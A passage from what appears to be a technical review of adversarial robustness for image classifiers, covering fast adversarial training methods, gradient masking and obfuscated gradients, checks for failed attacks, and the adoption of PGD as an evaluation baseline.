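Length can't be the whole explanation either. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* describes N-FGSM, a later one-step method that adds strong noise and omits the projection. This makes the perturbations larger, yet N-FGSM avoids the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the training images also prevents the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity. Noise may therefore affect the network as well as the length of the attack's step.

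*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed that random starts let the network recover each time a collapse begins, because they still sometimes find a harmful direction. To test this, it removed the random start and ran PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to overfit. The network collapsed several times but recovered. With the random start alone, training broke down after about 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, so short training schedules can hide the problem. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) judged that earlier methods still did not adequately explain the mechanism.

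### Penalising misaligned gradients

If the collapse comes from misaligned gradients, a penalty on misalignment should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added this term to the loss of FGSM training and called the method GradAlign:

λ·(1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )).

The weight λ was 0.2 at ε = 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. They trained five ResNet-18 networks for each method, without early stopping, and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts. The average accuracies were:

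| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets. The 9.9% for two-step PGD has a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of those networks must have collapsed and others not. More steps make the collapse less likely, but two steps do not always prevent it.

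The GradAlign penalty made FGSM training about three times slower, because training has to differentiate through an input gradient. That is roughly as slow as PGD training with five steps, counted in passes through the network. At 8/255, two-step PGD is both faster and slightly better than FGSM with GradAlign. The penalty is more useful at 16/255, where two-step training is unreliable. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* later simplified GradAlign by comparing logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time, and then found that noise alone was enough.

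On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but FGSM training with a random start collapsed at 6/255 after about three epochs. Final accuracy under PGD at 6/255 was 20.6% without the random start and 0.1% with it. This is the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't have the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

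### Penalising curvature directly

PGD training has the opposite effect on the loss surface. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on examples from DeepFool, another multi-step attack. The curvature of the loss around test images fell sharply. At ε = 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD, so a single step was now almost as effective against the network as twenty.

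They then asked whether low curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it. Near an image, they approximate the loss by a quadratic function with gradient g and largest curvature ν. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer. The Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that does so is at least

(‖g‖₂/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1),

with equality when g points in the direction of greatest curvature. For ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, the length is 1 if the loss is linear and 0.5 if ν = 4. Curvature makes the loss climb faster along the path, so a shorter perturbation is enough.

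This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that too much linearity causes adversarial examples, because a linear loss makes a network vulnerable only if it is steep. The bound also shrinks as the gradient grows, so robustness needs a small gradient as well as low curvature.

To test the idea, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and penalised curvature instead. Their method, CURE, adds

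γ·‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂²

to the loss on the clean image. Here z is the sign of the input gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is a short distance. The change in the gradient over this distance, divided by h, approximates the curvature along z. They chose this direction because the gradient tends to line up with the direction of greatest curvature.

The scale of h is unclear. The paper gives h = 1.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which would move each colour value by only 0.03 of a level. On a 0-to-1 scale, the same h would move each value by about seven levels, close to the budget of eight. The 0-to-1 scale seems more likely, since a penalty computed over a tiny distance could miss curvature further out in the box.

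After 20 epochs of extra training with CURE, two CIFAR-10 networks had these accuracies under 20-step PGD at ε = 8. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues' networks:

| Training | Smaller network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe these levels as comparable to adversarial training, which is generous given gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 points. Still, the network reached these levels without seeing any adversarial examples during the extra training, so lower curvature seems to account for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

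### Penalising the linearisation error

Curvature at one distance is only a stand-in for what makes FGSM fail, which is the error of its linear prediction across the whole box. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalises this error itself. It defines

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|,

which is the largest linearisation error in the box. (This γ is unrelated to the weight in CURE.) The method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), adds two terms to the loss on the clean image:

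λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|δ*·∇ₓL(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest error. The first term makes the loss more linear. The second makes it less steep in the direction δ*. They belong together because, by the definition of γ(ε, x), no perturbation δ can change the loss by more than |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ(ε, x).

Training still includes an inner attack to find δ*, but this attack searches for non-linearity instead of high loss. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports that this search needs far fewer steps than PGD training. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, a wide residual network trained with two steps had 90.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 46.5% under the method's own untargeted PGD attack at 8/255.

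Some of the apparent saving in computation may come from comparisons with weak baselines. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step PGD training reached 48.4% on a smaller network, using a step size of ε/2 and starting from the clean image. A three-step baseline in earlier work by others reached only 32.5%, even under a weaker test, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect its step size was the reason. With good settings, a few steps of ordinary PGD training can therefore do about as well as LLR for the same amount of computation.

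### Does flattening only blunt weak attacks?

FGSM training shows why such results need care, because a method that reshapes the loss near the image could stop an attack from finding adversarial examples without removing them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves note that small gradients can hinder gradient-based attacks on a network that is still vulnerable.

Longer PGD attacks and SPSA, an attack that doesn't use gradients, provide reasonable evidence that the wide CURE network isn't masking its gradients. The network's accuracy was 41.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 41.1% under both 40 and 100. SPSA estimates slopes by comparing loss values at nearby points, so one would expect it to do better than PGD if the gradients were misleading. It did worse, leaving accuracy at 44.5%, and the two attacks reached similar losses on most of 1,000 individual images. However, SPSA is a fairly weak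 attack in thousands of dimensions, so its failure to beat PGD proves little alone.

MultiTargeted, a stronger PGD attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, lowered LLR's accuracy from 46.5% to 44.5%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GradAlign with AutoAttack. At ε = 8/255, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 44.5%, still above the 42.8% of a network trained with a random start. Other robust networks typically lose 2 to 3 points under AutoAttack at this budget, so there is little sign of masking. At 16/255, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 20.6%. They describe this as the same tendency, but the drop is more than eight points, over a quarter of the measured robustness. Without a matching AutoAttack result for ten-step PGD training, it's hard to tell whether the GradAlign penalty or the large budget caused the larger drop.

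### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

Recent work mostly keeps the one-step attack and changes other parts of the training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) groups these methods by what they adjust. Some vary the step size, some reuse perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points, and others add penalties. One penalty, ELLE (2024), is a form of local linearity regularisation that requires less computation.

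You and Lee's own method, which they presented at a conference in 2025 and posted as a preprint in January 2026, replaces the loss. The loss is a complicated function of the image, but a simple convex function of the logits. Let Δ be the change in the logits that a perturbation δ causes, p the network's class probabilities on the clean image, and y a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Then

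L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + Δ·(p − y) + ¼‖Δ‖₂².

This is a Taylor expansion in the logits, where p − y is the gradient of cross-entropy. The curvature of cross-entropy in any direction is at most ½, and multiplying by the expansion's factor of ½ gives the ¼. This bound has no unknown constant that depends on the network, unlike the bounds on linearisation error in the input.

Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and the logits on the clean image are (2, 0). The loss is 0.13 and p − y is (−0.12, 0.12). If a perturbation changes the logits to (0, 1), then Δ is (−2, 1), the bound is 0.13 + 0.36 + 1.25 = 1.73, and the true loss is 1.31.

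Training on the bound lowers the loss on the clean image and penalizes changes the perturbation makes to the logits, even where those changes would barely affect the loss. You and Lee note that the bound is pessimistic and produces large parameter gradients, so one version of their method starts with the bound and shifts gradually to the ordinary adversarial loss. They report that the bound significantly improves the robustness of existing fast methods, adds little training time and produces smoother loss surfaces.

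The last term of the bound closely resembles the penalty in adversarial logit pairing. Networks trained with that method appeared robust until they were tested with longer attacks, so networks trained this way need strong tests too. The inequality also holds separately for each δ and doesn't help the attack find the worst one. In the one-value example, FGSM moves to δ = −1, where the loss is close to 0. If the logits hardly change there, the bound is also small, even though the loss at δ = 1 is 3.

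## When the gradient gives the attack no useful direction

In the two-input example, FGSM missed the maximum, but PGD found it because each gradient was accurate at the point where the attacker computed it. Recomputing the gradient doesn't help if the result is always zero, random or undefined. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays at a point with a zero gradient however many steps it takes. A random start helps only if the gradient is non-zero elsewhere in the box.

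This kind of gradient masking is more serious than the kind one-step training usually causes. PGD can overcome that kind, but here the attacker has to change how they compute the gradient.

### Confident networks and rounding

A very confident network can lose its gradient to rounding. Let zᵢ be the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. Croce and Hein write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

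∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ,

where the sum covers the wrong classes. If the network gives the correct class nearly all the probability, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes. With two classes and a margin m between the correct logit and the wrong one, both weights have size 1/(1 + eᵐ):

| Margin | Exact size of both weights | Correct class's weight in 32-bit arithmetic | Wrong class's weight in 32-bit arithmetic |
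|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 5, the gradient is small but usable, because the sign step uses only the gradient's sign, not its size, and moves every colour value by the full α.

At a margin of 20, p_y rounds to exactly 1 because the 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. This removes the correct class's term, which is half of the gradient. The attack still steps in the direction that raises the wrong logit, but it no longer accounts for the step's effect on the correct one. Suppose raising a colour value by one unit raises the wrong logit by 0.1 and the correct logit by 0.4. The attack should lower that value, but with the rounded gradient it raises the value instead.

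At a margin of 120, the wrong class's weight is also smaller than 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive 32-bit number, so the whole gradient is zero. This happens at margins above about 104 for 32-bit numbers, 17 for 16-bit numbers, and 745 for 64-bit numbers.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in undefended networks that classify ballot bubbles as filled or empty. These networks often assign nearly all the probability to one answer. On a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the first PGD gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested. In a comparison of two similar-looking marks, the one with a zero gradient had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, while the one with a non-zero gradient had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. The larger margin between the logits gives the gradient a weight of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which 32-bit numbers can hold only at reduced precision, and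 some hardware and software round numbers this small to zero.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, produces such margins because the network divides its logits by a constant T before computing probabilities during training, but not at test time. With T = 24, a margin of 5 in training becomes a margin of 120 at test time. The network's answers stay the same, because multiplying all the logits by a positive number doesn't change which is largest.

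This also suggests a simple test, which is to divide the logits by a constant and rerun the attack. Croce and Hein tried constants of 10, 100 and 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling made PGD much stronger, although it doesn't change the network's prediction for any image.

### Losses that use the logits directly

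An attacker can avoid the problem by leaving the probabilities out of the loss. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks and found a difference between two logits the most effective. The untargeted version is

CW(x, y) = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y.

The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, z_j − z_y, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. By contrast, with k classes, a cross-entropy between log 2 and log k can occur whether the network is right or wrong. The gradient of the margin loss is ∇ₓz_j − ∇ₓz_y. The weights on the two logit gradients stay at 1 and −1 however confident the network is, so confidence can't make the gradient vanish.

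*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks, one of which was trained with a penalty on large weights. With an objective based on logits, the attack succeeded on 100% of images. With an objective based on probabilities or cross-entropy, it succeeded on 93.41% of images for the network trained with the penalty and 88.62% for the other.

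Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference of logits to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃),

where z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If every logit z becomes cz + b, with c positive, b cancels in both differences and c cancels in the ratio, so the loss stays the same. Take logits of 120, 0 and −40, with the first class correct. The DLR loss is −120/160 = −0.75, and the Carlini–Wagner loss is −120. After division by 1,000, the DLR loss is still −0.75, but the Carlini–Wagner loss is −0.12. That change is harmless for a sign step unless the rescaling is extreme enough to cause rounding errors.

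The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* used only its numerator, which is the Carlini–Wagner loss.

APGD left 43 networks with an average accuracy of 54.00% using cross-entropy, 49.46% using the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% using the DLR loss. On individual networks, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

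The DLR loss's advantage over cross-entropy comes mostly from networks with poor gradients. A 2020 network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 0.49% with the DLR loss. Cross-entropy worked better on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, where one run left 44.75% accuracy, while five runs with the DLR loss left 46.03%.

A margin loss follows only the highest-scoring wrong class, even when the attack can succeed only by moving towards a different one. In the earlier linear example, it would follow rival class A, as FGSM did, although only a move towards B could succeed. Croce and Hein therefore also made a targeted version of the DLR loss and ran it against nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted attack lowered accuracy further than five untargeted runs did on 35 of the 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy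 was 46.03% after the untargeted runs and 44.28% after the targeted attack.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits so that the gap between the two highest always equals a chosen number t. An earlier version of their loss used t = 1, but they now choose t to minimise the worst-case rounding error relative to the size of the gradient. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + eᵗ), which gives t ≈ 1.28. Compared with t = 1, that lowers this worst-case error by only about 3%, but the difference is larger with more classes.

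They report that the new loss beats cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss, the DLR loss and their own earlier version on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attribute cross-entropy's failures to rounding, but rescaling the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class receives, so reducing rounding error may not explain the whole improvement.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds and, for each, describe a way for an attack to get around it.

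**Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect because part of the computation has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of eight levels before classification. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the rounded value jumps.

The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces the problematic part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is a preprocessing function q that returns nearly the same image, the simplest approximation is q(x) ≈ x, whose derivative is 1. For a classifier f, this gives

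∇ₓf(q(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at q(x).

The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. It belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation in the forward pass, the attack was many times weaker on one defence and completely ineffective on another, presumably because it was then attacking a different function.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that change the image or the network at random. One gradient then describes only one random draw. The attacker can instead average gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), because

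∇ₓE[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓf(t(x))],

where t is the random transformation. For example, suppose one entry of the gradient is 0.1 on average and varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw has the right sign 63% of the time, an average of 10 draws 85%, and an average of 100 draws over 99.9%. For a unit with equal weights, 63% correct signs achieve only about a quarter of the best possible shift, and 85% achieve about 70%. Taking many small steps also averages out some of the noise, but the attack may need a great many.

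**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run. Backpropagation multiplies the runs' derivatives together. Over a hundred runs, factors of 0.5 multiply to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and factors of 2 to about 10³⁰. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the defence leaves h(z) unchanged, and searching over z instead of x.

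### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat model that each defence had claimed. The percentages give the accuracy that remained:

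| Defence | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

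Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the original evaluation, an attack designed for such codes left accuracy at 50% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry with the amount by which the colour value exceeds that entry's threshold, or zero if it doesn't. For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, then zeros, so the gradient exists wherever the code contains a one. This attack lowered accuracy to 0%.

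Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training had apparently raised accuracy to 80%. The new attack lowered it to 30%, below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues suggest that training against the weaker attack did not make the network robust to the stronger one.

A limited attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with random resizing and padding. The defence's creators attacked only a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. Averaging over the full distribution of patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

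Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect search for the nearest image would leave these unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and alters them. They then attacked with BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images, so part of the defence's remaining accuracy comes from the imperfect search.

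The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy that either had claimed.

### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make an evaluator doubt the attack, such as a single-step attack outperforming an iterative one. An iterative attack can reach every point that a single step can, so it has probably become stuck. Its steps may also have been too short, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing experiments.

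Another sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples made on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

Croce and Hein found a similar pattern on a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and therefore has a very jagged loss. Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 20.44%, while APGD lowered it only to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss. Such a result doesn't prove that the gradient is useless, though. On Mądry's MNIST network, Square Attack also beat APGD, lowering accuracy to 88.56% compared with 90.57%, but PGD with enough restarts lowers it to 88.21%.

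Random sampling is a related check. If 100,000 random points in the box include an adversarial example and the gradient attack found none, following the gradient worked worse than choosing points at random.

Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows, because a larger box contains every point of a smaller one. With an unlimited budget the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. The ballot networks violated both rules under APGD with cross-entropy. "Mixed" means that the training data also included marginal marks:

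| Network and training data | Loss | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Logit margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
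| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Logit margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

On the first network, the cross-entropy attack became weaker as the budget grew. This may be because APGD's first step is twice the budget, so a larger budget moves the image further into regions where the gradient is zero. The last network had zero gradients for all 1,000 bubbles, yet the margin loss barely lowered its accuracy at 16/255 either. A vanishing gradient makes a robustness score untrustworthy, but it doesn't mean the true robustness is low.

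An attack that fails and doesn't improve with more steps is also suspect, because extra steps do nothing when the gradient is zero. This sign is weak by itself. On the networks Doldo and colleagues tested, going from 500 to 1,000 steps also barely lowered accuracy, but because PGD had already levelled off or entered a cycle. The evaluator should check whether the loss rose before it levelled off.

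### Finding out why an attack failed

These signs reveal that something is wrong but not what. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks, each with a suggested repair:

- The input gradient is exactly zero, or computing it returns an error. The attacker should use BPDA or work from the logits.
- The loss changes by at least 10% on average between the image and 100 random points very close to it. The attacker should average gradients over random draws or nearby points.
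- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that the network classifies correctly. The code should return the best point.
- The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps. The attack needs more or longer steps.
- The attack fools a simplified copy of the network but not the defended one. The attacker should include the whole defence in the computation.
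- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails. The attacker should try a different loss.

The third failure is a programming mistake that makes the attack discard adversarial examples it reaches along its path. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. It matters most when the loss is jagged. On the k-winners-take-all network, the original attack discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

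They tested the checks on defences whose published evaluations were known to be wrong, and repaired each attack accordingly. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images per defence:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
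| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Using the logits was enough to attack defensive distillation. Attacking the k-winners-take-all network required averaging gradients over 2,000 random points around the image, correcting the code and taking more steps. The diverse ensemble's gradients were fine, but its original evaluation used only ten PGD steps.

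The DLR loss failed badly on two of these defences. Deep neural rejection adds a class for suspicious inputs, and its scores all become nearly equal far from the training data. This makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small, so the loss saturates. Logit losses also have limits on some random networks. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022), the Carlini–Wagner loss strengthened the attack on one stochastic model but not on a Bayesian network, which draws its weights at random and averages the resulting probabilities.

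Pintor and colleagues also ran their checks on six published robust networks, including Carmon2019, and called all six evaluations unreliable because attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on some images. That conclusion seems too strong, because they used only ten images per network for this check, and an unlimited attack can get stuck far outside a box of 8/255 without getting stuck inside it. They also warn that passing every check doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

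The checks can also support a result. Earlier studies disagreed on whether networks with more parameters than they need to fit their training data are more or less robust. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that larger networks were more robust under PGD, and neither the six checks nor AutoAttack showed any sign that the attack had failed.

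### Recent cases

Research from 2025 and 2026 still finds gradient masking, but reports particular cases rather than a failure rate like the seven in nine from ICLR 2018. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes two. Networks trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can look more robust than they are when certain training settings cause masking. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many steps, have also passed tests in which the attack's code computed the wrong gradient. The review found no single testing procedure that covers deterministic, random and multimodal systems and AI agents.

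*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. Replacing the gradient of one such defence with random noise left the attack about as strong. The original gradient therefore gave the attack little useful information, and the paper attributes the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

*Fluently Lying* (2026) uses the warning signs of gradient masking to argue that the unusual behaviour it reports in an object detector under attack is genuine. White-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred attacks had almost none, which is the opposite of the usual pattern under masking. The effect also grew steadily from 10 steps of PGD to 100 steps of APGD. The paper leaves a full AutoAttack evaluation to future work.

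*DRIFT* (2025) checks its defence's gradients by measuring slopes directly. For a random direction v of length 1 and a small distance η, it compares v·∇ₓL with

(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η.

On ImageNet, the median length of the gradient was 1.67, and the two slopes typically differed by between 0.001 and 0.01. The paper concludes that the gradients are informative, but if these are absolute differences, the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, a gradient of length 1.67 gives a slope of only about 0.004 in a typical random direction, so the differences would be about as large as the slopes.

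The comparison also can't detect every kind of masking. If rounding reduces the loss to zero all around the image, both slopes are zero and therefore agree, so *DRIFT* also measures the gradient's length. A gradient can also be non-zero and correct but still mislead the attack. In the earlier one-value example, measuring over a distance of 0.01 would confirm the slope of −0.5 at the clean input, but FGSM would still move to the harmless end of the range.

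## PGD as the standard baseline for robustness evaluation

A researcher who proposes a defence usually also chooses the attack used to test it, and a weak attack makes the defence look strong. An agreed baseline narrows this choice. PGD became that baseline after 2017, though the method predates its use on deep networks.

### Projected gradients before deep networks

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked malware detectors with projected gradients four years before Mądry and colleagues' paper. (Their preprint dates from 2017.) A detector computes a score g(x), which is negative for files it considers harmless. Starting from a malicious file x₀, the attacker tries to

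minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed. Each step has a fixed length and goes against the gradient of g. If a step leaves the allowed region, the algorithm projects the point back onto the region's boundary. Mądry and colleagues' version differs mainly in its sign steps and random start.

The main test used PDF malware detectors that counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, but removing them may corrupt the file, so the attack could only raise the counts, by a total of at most d_max. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. The attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight, just as the steepest ℓ1 step changes only one entry.

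Small neural networks seemed much harder to fool, and Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the score. The networks ended in a sigmoid unit with output g, so the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is only 0.001 when g is 0.999. The attack takes steps of fixed length but ends once a step barely improves the score, so it stopped early on most files. It became much more successful with an extra term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, which gave it a direction to follow where g was flat. The first tests with projected gradients had already run into a form of gradient masking.

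### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a competition for the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) to have independent teams attack each other's defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round. The attackers could neither read nor query the defences, so their adversarial examples had to transfer from other models.

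The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs, in batches of 100. Each batch had a randomly chosen ℓ∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255 and a time limit of 500 seconds. The organisers' code then projected every image back into the allowed box, so no team could exceed the budget. An attack's score was the share of image-and-defence pairs on which it succeeded, and a defence's score was the share of adversarial images it classified correctly.

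| Track | Best baseline | Baseline's score | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | FGSM | 34.6% | 78.2% |
| Targeted attack | Iterated steps towards the target class | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| Defence | Ensemble adversarial training | 77.3% | 95.3% |

The same team won both attack tracks by adding momentum to BIM. Its untargeted attack took ten steps of ε/10 against a weighted average of the logits of eight networks. The lead over FGSM therefore comes from combining iteration, momentum and several networks, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

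The defence scores show why an average over attacks is a poor measure of robustness. The winning defence, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, classified 95.3% of images correctly on average but only 11.8% under the most effective attack against it. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, ranked 24th. Even a worst-case score overstates robustness, because it uses one attack for all images, whereas robust accuracy counts an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it. The second-placed defence relied on randomisation and scored 92.4%. Athalye and colleagues later used a white-box attack to reduce the accuracy of random resizing and padding, a defence by the same team, to 0%.

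Kurakin and colleagues concluded that it is not enough to test a defence against one attack, or against a set of attacks that the defence's creators prepared in advance. They also objected to the name "projected gradient descent", because it already meant a more general optimisation method, and because BIM projects in the same way and differs from PGD only in its starting point.

### The open challenges

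The table shows accuracy under different attacks for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the public attack challenge by Mądry's group. The first row gives the group's own figures as Croce and Hein list them, and the last two rows come from Tashiro and colleagues' comparison.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |
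| Tuned PGD, uniform random starts | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| PGD, output-diversified starts | 88.13% | 44.00% |

By 2020, attacks that were far more varied and used far more computation had lowered the published accuracy of PGD-trained networks under attack by only 1.5 points on MNIST and 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. Over the same period, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several other defences to 0%. PGD's original estimate was therefore close to the best available one for the PGD-trained networks, which gave researchers good reason to trust it. But because these networks were trained on PGD examples, the result doesn't show that PGD works equally well on other defences.

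### Why researchers adopted PGD

Kurakin and colleagues note in their competition report that iterating the fast step about 40 times is a good compromise between FGSM and the slow but strong L-BFGS attack. A 20-step attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 200,000 gradients, as many as four training passes through the 50,000 training images.

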